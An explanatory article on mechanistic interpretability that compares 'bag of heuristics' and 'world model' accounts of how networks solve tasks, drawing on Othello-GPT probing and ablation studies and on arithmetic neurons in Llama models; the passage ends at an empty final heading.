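# Bags of heuristics and world models: how trained networks solve their tasks

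## What is the difference between a bag of heuristics and a world model?

Neural networks learn tasks from examples. The people who train a network choose its architecture and data, but not the method it uses to reach its answers, and that method is hard to make out from millions or billions of numerical weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover the method by studying the computations inside the trained network. Researchers in the field have long disagreed about whether a network that does well at a task has built an internal model of whatever the task is about (a world model) or accumulated many small rules of thumb (a bag of heuristics). The difference matters in practice because the two can give the same answers on nearly every ordinary input but fail in different places.

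### One task solved in two ways

Suppose a walker starts in the bottom-left corner of a four-by-four grid. The input is a string of moves (N, S, E, W), and the task is to say whether the route stays on the grid.

One solution keeps two numbers, a column and a row, both starting at 1. Each move raises or lowers one of them by 1. If either number drops below 1 or rises above 4, the route is illegal.

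The other solution uses the moves to add up points for "legal" and "illegal", without tracking the walker's position, and chooses the answer with the higher total. "Legal" starts with one point. If the last four moves all go the same way, "illegal" gets two points, because four steps in a line always take the walker off a grid four squares wide. If the first move goes west or south, "illegal" gets two points. If the last move undoes the one before it, "legal" gets another point, since the walker is back where it just was.

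On the route EENW, the two solutions agree: the position ends at column 2, row 2, none of the point rules applies, and both answers are "legal". They also agree that EEEE is illegal. They disagree on EENEE. The column reaches 5, so the route is illegal, but the step north interrupts the run of easts, so no point rule applies and the points give "legal". Someone could add a rule against four easts in the last five moves, but EENNEE would still be labeled legal. The rule about undoing a move also fails on EEEEW, where it adds a point for "legal" although the walker has already left the grid. With enough rules, the list would still be right on almost every route that anyone is likely to try. Most of its errors would be on inputs that are out of distribution, meaning of a kind that was rare or absent in training.

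### The terms

A heuristic, or local rule, is a simple function inside a network that responds to one limited pattern in the input and pushes the output one way, though not always correctly. The pseudonymous writer Sodium, in *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* (2024), describes it as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" learned from the training data, such as a true-or-false test, an arithmetic operation or a lookup. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), describes a network that judged photographs of skin lesions and learned to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of cancer, because malignant lesions in its training photographs were more likely to have a ruler beside them.

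A bag of heuristics is a mechanism that produces an answer by adding up the outputs of many local rules, each of which covers only some cases and is not sufficient alone. A unified algorithm, by contrast, is one compact procedure that covers all cases of a task. The phrase "bag of heuristics" spread in 2024 through *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a report on a network trained on the board game Othello, and through parallel work on arithmetic.

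A world model is an internal state that mirrors the structure of the task's world and that the network uses to produce its output. People use the term loosely, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, tried to pin it down. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner that sees a living room through a camera and keeps track of its own place on a floor plan. In general terms there is a world, an observation function α that turns a state w of the world into the network's input, and a first stretch of the network, f₁, that turns the input into internal activity. That activity contains a world model if a simple function g can read the model off it, and if the reading matches a simple description φ of the world itself:

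φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

On the grid, w is the walker's actual route, α(w) is the string of letters, and φ(w) is the column and row a person would find by looking at the grid. The equation requires that reading the network's activity gives the same column and row. Both g and φ must be simple (g is typically linear, a weighted sum), because otherwise almost any activity would count as a model of something.

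Li and his co-authors add conditions to rule out trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input. The grid fails this test because the column is just 1 plus the number of easts minus the number of wests, so finding the column inside a network would not show that the network had learned a world model. The example passes if the edges are walls, so that a walker who bumps into one stays put, and the task is to tell whether the last move was a bump. EEEEEW then ends in column 3, while the plain sum gives 5.

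Even here, a unified algorithm doesn't have to replay the route move by move. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu et al., 2022) gives a procedure for locating a walker on a line between two walls, which is to find the last time the walker was at a wall and add up the moves since then. On EEEEEW, the walker was last at a wall after the fifth move, in column 4, and one step west then puts it in column 3. A network can do this in a small, fixed number of layers, regardless of the route's length.

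A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could recover it from the output. A network trained to announce the walker's column has to represent the column somewhere, so that representation is not emergent. A world model is *causal* if changing it changes the output in the way the model predicts. Li and colleagues take their example from a 2017 study of a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of the network's units tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held that unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

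This deliberately modest definition requires a representation of the current state but not the ability to simulate what would happen next. Mitchell's definition is stricter, requiring a compressed model that captures causes and can be run forward. She borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that runs from a lookup table through a map and an orrery (a mechanical model of the planets) to a full simulator. Li and colleagues' definition falls near the map. Look-ahead, which is internal computation about future moves that influences the choice of the present one, is higher on the scale. Much of the disagreement over world models comes from people applying definitions from different points on this scale to the same network.

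The definition also allows for networks that combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately, and Li and colleagues think many of them may be such mixtures. They treat an approximate fit as evidence of a world model that explains part of the network's behaviour.

### Two questions, four combinations

"Does it have a world model, or is it just heuristics?" combines two questions. The first is whether the network holds a shared internal state of its task, such as the walker's position, that its answers depend on. The second is whether the network uses a compact procedure or many local rules to compute, including to fill in and read any such state. Either answer to the first question is compatible with either answer to the second, as these invented networks show.

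| | Compact procedure | Many local rules |
|---|---|---|
| Shared internal state | The network stores column and row, and one update rule handles every move. | The network stores column and row, but separate rules fill them in: one for routes that open with EE, another for a north that follows a south, and hundreds more. |
| No shared internal state | The task is to say whether the route ends on a dark square of a chequered grid, starting from a dark one. The network checks only whether the number of moves is even. | The network adds up points for "legal" and "illegal" from patterns in the recent moves. |

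The top right-hand cell causes the most confusion. A network of that kind has a world model by the definition of Li and colleagues, and it is also a bag of heuristics, so a researcher who finds the stored position and a researcher who finds the hundreds of rules may both be right. Filling in the state and reading it can come apart as well. A network could need a hundred rules to work out the position and then a single comparison to see whether the next step hits a wall. (Whether "compact" and "many" are really different in kind, or only in degree, is itself in dispute.)

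Memorisation is a third possibility. A network that has memorised the task stores particular inputs with their answers, so it can't work out the answer for a new input. There are 1,048,576 different routes of ten moves and about 1.1 trillion of twenty, so the network soon runs out of room to store them as routes get longer. A local rule covers a whole class of inputs. For example, the rule about four easts at the end settles 4,096 of the ten-move routes, including any that never appeared in training. For this reason, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) places the bag of heuristics between memorisation and a robust algorithm.

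Accuracy doesn't show which of the three methods a network uses, so researchers have to examine its internal workings. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences. It would never make a mistake, but hardly anyone would say it had a model of the game.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this debate are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which may be words, numbers or game moves, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds to it. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added.

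Two kinds of component write to the residual stream. Attention heads mainly move information between positions, such as from an early move to the latest one. Feed-forward layers, known as MLPs, work on one position at a time. Each MLP neuron fires on some input pattern and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly it fires. The network then turns the last vector into logits, one score for each possible output, and the logits into probabilities. A circuit is the subset of components that carries out a given task.

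Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has independent directions, so the features overlap and can interfere with each other. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis for large language models. If it is right, a neuron that seems to follow a messy rule may be responding to several clean features. Features can also be more complex than a single on-off signal. For example, some networks represent numbers with Fourier features, which are sines and cosines with fixed periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100.

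### How researchers look inside

Since the final vector is a sum, a researcher can convert the vector that one neuron writes into logits by itself and see which answers' logits it raises. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in the language model Llama3-8B that fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Given "226 – 68 =", it raises the logit of the right answer, 158, but also those of nearby wrong answers, so other neurons have to distinguish between them. The method is less informative about neurons that affect the answer only through later layers.

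A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activations. For the walled grid, a researcher could record the activations on thousands of routes, train a probe to predict the column, and test it on new routes. High accuracy would show that the column can be recovered from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues imagine a network that has a perfect copy of the world's state in only one half of its activations, while its later layers read only the other half. This is somewhat plausible because activations have so many dimensions that even a linear probe can often pick out a simple fact that plays no part in the output.

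A more powerful probe creates another problem because it may compute the answer itself. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell imagines a network whose activations hold only a compressed list of the moves so far. A strong enough nonlinear probe could learn to reconstruct the board from that list, and the network would get credit for the probe's computation. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports the same concern about complex probes. One check is to train the probe on a random transformation of the input. If it does just as well there, its success is little evidence of what the network has learned.

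The better answer is to change the internal state and watch the output. In the grid example, a researcher would edit the activations so that the probe reads column 4 instead of column 2, supply one more step east, and see whether the output now indicates a bump. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers considers the objection that correlations are easy to find and cites similar edits to the Othello network's internal board.

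Activation patching takes the replacement activity from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves the activations from the first prompt, then runs the second while overwriting one chosen part with its saved activations, and measures how far the logits shift from Rome towards Paris. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift suggests that the patched part helps process which landmark it is. Copying activity from a prompt that works into a corrupted one tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether the part is necessary to keep it.

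Ablation is a blunter method. The researcher switches off a neuron or component, by setting it to zero or to its average, and measures how much performance drops. The average is usually the safer choice because zero has no special meaning inside a network, but either one removes everything the part was doing, including what is irrelevant to the task. Ablation can also understate a part's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when another fails, and cite a case in which they compensated for about 70 per cent of the ablation's effect. This complicates the search for a bag of heuristics, in which many rules push towards the same answer at once. If removing one neuron barely changes the output, the neuron may have been doing nothing, or many others may have been doing the same job.

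## How does a transformer trained on Othello work out which moves are legal?

Othello is a board game for two players, black and white, on an eight-by-eight grid. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares. A move is legal if it puts a disc on an empty square and traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line (across, down or diagonally) between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

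In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with 8 layers and about 25 million parameters, to predict the next move in a game of Othello. Its training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as C5, C6, D6. The network never saw the board or the rules. Because the moves were random, learning strategy would not have helped it predict them, and the best it could do was spread its probability evenly over the legal moves.

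After training, the transformer's top prediction was illegal in 0.01 per cent of positions, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this. Li and his co-authors trained a second network without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of the game tree, and its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

### A board inside the network

The researchers then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Small nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, but linear probes always got at least 20 per cent wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) traced the linear probes' errors to these labels. The network records each square as "mine" (held by the player about to move), "yours" or empty instead.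 When the labels are changed to match, a linear probe is right on about 99 per cent of squares from the middle layers onwards.

Both groups also edited the network's internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues changed a square by adding one of the probe's vectors, such as the one for "mine", to the residual stream. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, counting both missed legal moves and predicted illegal ones, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues had similar success even with boards that no legal game can reach.

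The probes could be working from a record of the moves rather than a representation of the board. A square is filled if it appears in the list of moves, so finding filled squares in the activations would not show a *learned* world model in the sense defined earlier. Colours are harder to get from the list because they depend on every flip. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the board probes with summaries of the moves that include who played on a square and how long ago, but never work out a flip. The comparison still supports a world model, most strongly with the mine-and-yours labels.

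In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) isolated single flips by taking 1,000 positions in which one legal move flips exactly one disc and another legal move leaves that disc alone. Both moves follow the same game history, but the probe's reading of the disc differed between them by about 14 logits, a factor of roughly a million in the odds.

The network also seems to keep only one copy of the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, deleted the directions that a linear probe had used and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 per cent, no better than guessing among three labels, so a linear probe could not find a second copy.

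Othello-GPT's answers therefore depend on a shared internal state. The remaining question is how the network works out the board from the moves, and the legal moves from the board.

### One position by hand

A short game shows what both steps involve. Letters stand for rows, from the top, and numbers for columns. Black starts on D4 and E5, white on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, white C6 and black D6. White is now to move, so white's discs are "mine". This is the part of the board that matters:

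| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | | | | | |
| C | | | theirs | mine | |
| D | | theirs | theirs | theirs | |
| E | | mine | theirs | ? | |
| F | | | | | |

The first step is to work out the colour of each disc. D5 is the tricky square because its disc has changed colour on every move. It started white, black's C5 turned it black, white's C6 turned it white again, and black's D6 turned it back to black.

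The second step is to decide whether white can play on E6, the square with the question mark. One way is to check a list of patterns, any one of which makes the move legal. For example, if E6 is empty, the move is legal when D6 is theirs and C6 is mine, or when D6 and C6 are both theirs and B6 is mine. There are 17 such patterns for E6: three going up, two down, four left, one right and seven along the diagonals.

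Two of the 17 patterns match here. Going up from E6, D6 is theirs and C6 is mine. Going left, E5 is theirs and E4 is mine. On the diagonal, D5 is theirs but C4 is empty, so that pattern fails. The other 14 fail too, but a single match is enough to make E6 legal. The only other legal move is C4, so an ideal network would give E6 and C4 a probability of one half each.

A programmer would probably write one loop that searches outward from any square in any direction, but a network could instead have a separate detector for each pattern on each square.

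### From the moves to the board

Working out which squares are filled is the easy part. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* describes a mechanism that is nearly complete after the attention step in layer 0, the first of eight layers. The token for the latest move marks its own square as filled, and attention heads in that layer bring in the squares of earlier moves. One head brings in the move just before the latest, and another brings in the one before that. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe could tell filled squares from empty ones 76.8 per cent of the time before these heads acted and 98.9 per cent of the time afterwards.

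The argument over heuristics begins with how the network works out the colour of each disc. The 2024 report that spread the phrase "bag of heuristics" proposed that the network adds up many small rules, each tied to one part of the board. Its main example is neuron 421 in layer 1, which a companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, examines in detail. If A4 was the last move, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

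The four squares form a line from the edge to the centre. If the disc on A4 trapped B4 and C4 against D4, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the player who took A4, the opponent of the player about to move. D4 is filled from the start of the game, so the rule can omit a check for whether it is empty.

Neuron 377 in layer 0 suppresses neuron 421, which keeps the rule off unless B4 has been played. If B4 appears earlier in the list of moves, three attention heads detect it and switch off neuron 377, so neuron 421 can fire when the model reads A4.

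The rule is sometimes wrong because it checks that B4 and C4 are filled but not whose discs are on them. Suppose B4 already belonged to the player who took A4, C4 belonged to the other player, and A4 was legal because it trapped a disc along the edge. No discs flip between A4 and D4, so C4 is still "mine", but neuron 421 pushes it towards "theirs". In these cases the network usually still reaches the right colours, but it takes more layers to do so. The rule also doesn't apply to the same shape elsewhere on the board.

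One well-understood neuron is weak evidence for a claim about 64 squares. The report's other evidence is that probe readings for many squares swing back and forth in layers 0 to 4 and settle around layer 5. Imperfect rules overriding one another would produce such swings. But Nanda and colleagues also saw the model's representation of the board improve from layer to layer. They described this as iterative refinement, which could happen without such rules. The report presents its account as a best guess and does not rule out a single compact algorithm operating alongside the rules.

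Some parts of the network are clearly less local. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the moves of the player about to move, and others that attend only to the opponent's. Such a head can serve every square at once. It seems to depend on the players taking turns, which they usually do, but the list of moves doesn't mark a missed turn. In *How High Is 0.6?*, the network's prediction is legal in 99.94 per cent of positions overall and in 98.67 per cent of positions after a missed turn. The network evidently has some way of handling missed turns, but its predictions are less reliable after them.

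They also found a direction in the activations for "this square has just been flipped". When they subtracted it for one flipped disc, the network's predictions moved towards the moves that would be legal if the disc had not flipped. Errors measured against that altered board fell from 1.69 to 0.49 per position. This was surprising because a list of flips would be most useful to a program that updates the board one move at a time, which an eight-layer transformer can't do for a 60-move game.

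Jim Maar studied the flips in a bachelor's thesis project, described in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025). Part of Maar's account consists of rules, each for a particular direction and number of discs. A rule is true when that many discs have to flip before the line reaches a disc of the player who has just moved. These rules resemble the one for A4, except that they take the colours into account. But a rule about the latest move isn't enough to determine what colour a disc was ten moves ago. Singh and colleagues credit Maar with finding global "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership from one point in the game to another, and they don't consider these circuits rule-based.

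Maar's work therefore counts against the view that the model's representation of the board is only a sum of local rules. Local rules may detect what the latest move changed, while a more general mechanism keeps track of the colours from earlier moves. Nobody has yet measured how much each contributes to the representation's accuracy.

### From the board to the legal moves

There is much better evidence on how the network uses a representation of the board once it has one. The 2024 report lists all 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, or 15 to 18 for each square on which a player can move. It then describes a search for neurons that fire when one of these patterns is on the board.

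To score a neuron, they used F1, which combines two measures. Precision, P, is the share of the neuron's firings that are right, meaning that one of its patterns really is present. Recall, R, is the share of positions containing one of its patterns in which the neuron fires. The formula is:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a neuron fires correctly in 90 positions, fires wrongly in 10 and fails to fire in 30 where it should, its precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is about 0.82. An F1 above 0.99 requires both precision and recall to be above 0.98.

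Across 60,000 board positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Each matched a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. A neuron for E6, for example, might respond both to the line going up and to the line going left. In layers 4, 5 and 6 alone, neurons with scores above 0.99 covered 75.2 per cent of all patterns. With a threshold of 0.9 and no restriction to neurons that serve a single move, coverage rose to 90.6 per cent. (The total of 1,036 includes 76 patterns for the four central squares, where no one can ever play. If the percentages use the same total, they slightly understate the coverage of patterns that matter.)

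The authors also ran ablations, with results that depended on the layer:

| Layers | Effect of switching off pattern neurons |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The authors found no significant number of pattern neurons to test. |
| 3 to 6 | The probability of the neuron's own move fell by 1.5 per cent on average; other squares changed by 0.03 per cent. |
| 7 | The probability of the neuron's own move rose by 15 per cent on average. |

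Each neuron in the middle layers promotes its own move and leaves the others nearly unchanged, as the account predicts. Its effect on that move is small, which is hard to interpret because several neurons may promote the same move.

The last layer is odder, because its pattern neurons lower the scores of legal moves. The proposed explanation is that the network has to give all legal moves equal probability. A square with two patterns, like E6, is no more legal than a square with one, so something has to even out the scores.

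Other rules are cruder. Before the last layers, illegal empty squares next to a filled one tend to score higher than other illegal squares. A legal move needs a filled neighbour, but not every empty square with one is legal, so this looks like a rule of thumb that later layers refine. Some neurons respond mainly to the move number, regardless of which moves were played. They could help because corners and edges are rarely playable early in a game and often playable late, but the experiments did not establish how the network uses them.

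Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict how strongly the neuron fires, using a sequence of up to four yes-or-no questions. The questions could be about the state of any square, the latest move or the squares flipped by that move. Each path through a tree amounts to a rule such as "E6 is empty and D6 is theirs and C6 is mine", and a neuron may have several such rules.

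The trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 with an R² above 0.7. R² is the share of the variation in a neuron's activity that the tree accounts for. An R² of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means the tree does no better than always guessing the average.

Two tests checked whether the trees had captured what the neurons do. In the first, the researchers replaced the well-described neurons with their trees, across whole layers at a time, and the network still predicted legal moves with high accuracy. When they instead removed the same neurons or held them at their average values, performance dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore preserve most of what the rest of the network uses from these neurons.

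The second test was more specific. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make it legal and used the trees to find the neurons that respond to the first. They set those neurons to zero and compared positions containing only the first pattern with positions containing only the second. If the trees are right, the damage should be greater in the first group. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the middle four-by-four block:

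| Effect on the move's probability | First pattern present | Second pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

The difference is in the expected direction, and it is tenfold on the strictest measure. But in about two-thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability after the network had lost the neurons thought to detect it. Singh and colleagues concluded that they had missed other mechanisms. Results were weaker for the 12 squares closest to the centre, which they took as a sign that those squares share more of their mechanisms.

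The trees leave more than half of the layer-5 neurons unexplained, because those neurons fall below the 0.7 threshold. Each tree also covers only one neuron, so it can't describe a computation spread over several neurons or carried out by attention heads. Four questions are often too few, since a pattern that traps three discs involves five squares. By a count of the lines on the board, 440 of the 1,036 patterns trap three or more. Some of the unexplained neurons may follow rules that are too long for these trees, and others may not follow rules at all.

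The network sometimes works out the legal moves before it has worked out the whole board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer that had every square's colour right with the first layer that had all the legal moves right. From about move 30, halfway through the game, the moves sometimes came first, and this became more common towards the end. It still happened when they checked only the squares needed to justify the legal moves. Late in a game most empty squares are playable, so a rule about an empty square's surroundings may often be enough. But the network seems to use the board alongside such rules, since editing its board representation in late positions left only 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edits.

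### Other networks and other rules

Other language models can learn Othello too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven on the game, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Mistral. Every model's error rate was below 0.1 per cent with the full set of synthetic games, but between about 8 and 17 per cent with 2 million games. Needing this much data would make sense if a network had to learn the patterns for each square separately, though a compact rule could also be hard to find.

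The two researchers also compared the models' internal activity. After they rotated one model's activations to line up with another's, the similarity was often above 80 per cent, and they concluded that the models had learned much the same board. However, the models in this comparison were trained on only 20,000 games and had not learned the rules reliably, since 24 to 38 per cent of their predictions on synthetic games were illegal. The study also did not examine how any of the models computes the board.

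In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) found stronger evidence for a shared board. They trained transformers on pairs of games with different rules. One variant of Othello flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line, so the same list of moves can lead to a different board than in standard Othello. A probe trained on one game could edit the network's board for the other almost as well as that game's own probe. A network with a separate bag of rules for each game might have kept two separate boards.

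A small circuit in the middle of the network distinguished the two games. It ran from one MLP layer through a single attention head to the next MLP layer. Chawla and colleagues steered this circuit on openings that fit both games. They considered only moves legal in one game but not the other, and measured the share of probability on those legal in ordinary Othello. The share was 0.48 before steering, and steering could raise it to 0.68 or lower it to 0.01. The circuit has an effect across the whole board, but it determines which set of rules the network uses and doesn't show how the network applies either set.

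The stored board also has a regular structure. A standard linear probe treats the 192 combinations of 64 squares and three labels as unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that combines one vector per square with one per label. It matched the standard probe's 99 per cent accuracy with little more than half the parameters. About 60 per cent of the squares whose vectors lay closest together were real neighbours on the board. This regularity contrasts with neuron 421, whose rule works in only one place, but the two findings are compatible because Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself computes with separate square and label vectors.

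The architecture does not guarantee any of this. Li and colleagues trained the same kind of network on about 140,000 games by human experts, and 5.17 per cent of its predictions were illegal. Their best probes misread 9.4 per cent of squares in this network, compared with 1.7 per cent in the network trained on random games. Cao and colleagues recount a later test by Keyon Vafa and co-authors, in which the network trained on expert games treated a move as legal after one opening and illegal after another that led to the same board. When the testers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. Random play reaches a far wider range of positions, so a network trained on it is less able to rely on rules that work only in familiar openings.

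Even the better network sometimes makes illegal moves. Cao and colleagues had it play 1,000 games against itself, sampling each move from its probabilities, and 885 games were legal throughout, which implies roughly one illegal move in 500. A short program that applied the rule of Othello would make none. The 2024 report suggests that the errors may come from rare positions that the local rules handle badly, but does not test this.

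Othello-GPT belongs mainly in the top right-hand cell of the earlier table. It has one shared board state, and mostly local rules build and read it. The evidence is stronger for how the rules read the board state, because researchers have matched hundreds of neurons to patterns and tested them by ablation. They have traced only one of the rules that build it in detail, though they have found signs of many more. They have also found attention heads and flip circuits that work across the whole board.

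## Do language models do arithmetic with many small rules?

Unlike Othello-GPT, which was trained on a single game, general-purpose language models learn arithmetic from text on many subjects. They could in principle use one compact procedure, since the column method taught in schools works for any two numbers. The main evidence that they instead use many local rules comes from Nikankin and colleagues, who examined Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None of the four had extra training in arithmetic.

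Each prompt was a bare arithmetic problem such as "226 – 68 =", with two numbers from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operations, ignoring remainders in division. The study covered only numbers that fit in one token, so results had to be below about 1,000 for the Llama models and 520 for the older two. A model therefore has to produce the whole answer in one step, with no written working. Llama3-8B gets 97 per cent of these additions right, 96 per cent of subtractions, 92 per cent of divisions and 84 per cent of multiplications.

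### From the whole network to 200 neurons per layer

The researchers first used activation patching to test one attention head or MLP layer at a time. They ran the model on "226 – 68 =" but replaced that component's activity with its activity from "21 + 17 =". They counted the component as important if the swap made 158, the correct answer, less likely or made 38, the answer to the other prompt, more likely.

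In Llama3-8B, the first MLP layer adds basic facts about each number to its token. For example, one neuron there fires for numbers above 100, and another for numbers ending in 8. Attention heads then copy both numbers and the operator to the last position, the equals sign, where MLPs in the second half of the network's 32 layers produce the answer. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai et al., 2025) also found that language models do mental arithmetic at the last token.

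To check that these parts were enough, Nikankin and his co-authors set everything outside the circuit to its average activity and calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

NL is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token, so it equals 1 when the right answer has the highest logit. M is the full model, c is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with every component set to its average. Suppose NL is 1 for the full model, 0.5 for ∅ and 0.98 for the circuit. Faithfulness is then 0.48 divided by 0.5, or 0.96, which is also the average score the researchers found across the four operations. This score is not the share of sums the circuit gets right, because an answer whose logit is 98 per cent of the highest still ranks below another token.

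The next test used linear probes to pick the right answer out of 1,000 possibilities. They succeeded only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards, so the MLPs from that layer on must be writing the answer. Patching single neurons narrowed the circuit further. About 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5 per cent, were enough for high faithfulness, which makes 3,200 neurons for each operation over 16 layers. The sets for two different operations share, on average, 54 per cent of their combined neurons.

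### What the neurons respond to

For each of these neurons, the researchers plotted its activity on a grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. The neuron described earlier, for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, appears on such a grid as a diagonal band. They sorted the patterns they could recognise into five types:

| Type of rule | The neuron fires when | Example |
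|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | an operand or the result leaves a given remainder | the result of a subtraction is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | an operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | the result of an addition has a 5 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | the two numbers are equal | in a subtraction, the neuron promotes 0 |
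| Several results | the result of a division is one of a few unrelated numbers | the result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

Some of these rules are direct heuristics, in which a neuron fires depending on both operands and raises the logits of suitable answers. One multiplication neuron responds to multiples of 13, and the ten numbers it promotes most, including 585, 936 and 546, are all multiples of 13. This rule is mathematically sound but leaves dozens of possible answers.

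Indirect heuristics typically depend on a single operand and pass information to later layers. For example, one addition neuron in layer 16 fires when the operands are small, but the numbers it promotes most start with 922, 169 and 322, which have no obvious connection to small operands.

### How 226 − 68 becomes 158

Other rules apply to this prompt besides the one for results between 150 and 180, such as one for an even first number. The table below shows how the small effects of these rules can add up to favor a single answer. For simplicity, each rule in the table adds one point to every number that fits it, whereas real neurons add different amounts.

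| Rule | 158 | 156 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result has a 5 in the tens place | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each rule supports at least thirty wrong answers, but 158 is the only number below 1,000 that fits all three rules. The points can be added in any order, and no rule depends on the results of the others.

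This explanation has a gap, however. A neuron's firing can't depend on whether the result ends in 8 before the network has computed that result, so the neuron has to respond to the operands. A difference ends in 8 for ten different pairs of last digits (6 and 8, 7 and 9, 8 and 0, and so on), so the rule already includes part of the subtraction. Nikankin and his co-authors show when such neurons fire, but not how they combine the two operands. Fourier features may supply this step, although the researchers regard them as only part of the mechanism.

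### Breaking and steering the answers

The matching procedure put 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation into at least one type. To test whether these labels were meaningful, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. They used 100 sums to which the rule applied and 100 to which it didn't, all of which the model had answered correctly before any neurons were switched off. Accuracy on the first group fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy on the second group generally fell less.

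Removing a whole rule therefore left most answers unchanged. One reason is that several rules support each answer. Another is that some neurons don't fire on sums that fit their rule, so removing them doesn't affect those sums.

In a second, much more destructive test, the researchers looked up which rules should apply to each sum and switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell far more than when they switched off the same number of neurons for other rules. This held in all four models, and the effect was stronger in the two Llama models than in the two older ones.

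The labels thus predict which neurons a given sum depends on, as the bag-of-heuristics account requires. A single procedure that used the same neurons for every sum would not fail so selectively, but a procedure with separate parts, such as one for each digit, might.

Steering a model to a chosen answer is a harder test than breaking its arithmetic, because far more changes spoil an answer than produce a particular one. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, first found 320 neurons whose removal cut Llama3-8B's accuracy on additions from 92 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Removing 320 random neurons had no effect. They then tried to change single digits, such as making the model answer 137 instead of 136 to "120 + 16 =". To do this, they switched off the 50 neurons most important for a final 6 and set the 50 most important for a final 7 to their usual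 activity on sums ending in 7.

This worked in 81 per cent of cases for the last digit and 68 per cent for the tens digit, but only 39 per cent for the hundreds digit, even with twice as many neurons. These results are for Llama3-8B, where the method worked best. The success rate for the last digit was 49 per cent in a smaller Llama model and 42 per cent in Llama3-70B. Changing a final 9 to a 0 almost always succeeded, while changing a 0 to a 4 usually failed, which would make sense if the model arranges the digits in a circle, with 9 next to 0.

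### Wrong answers and early training

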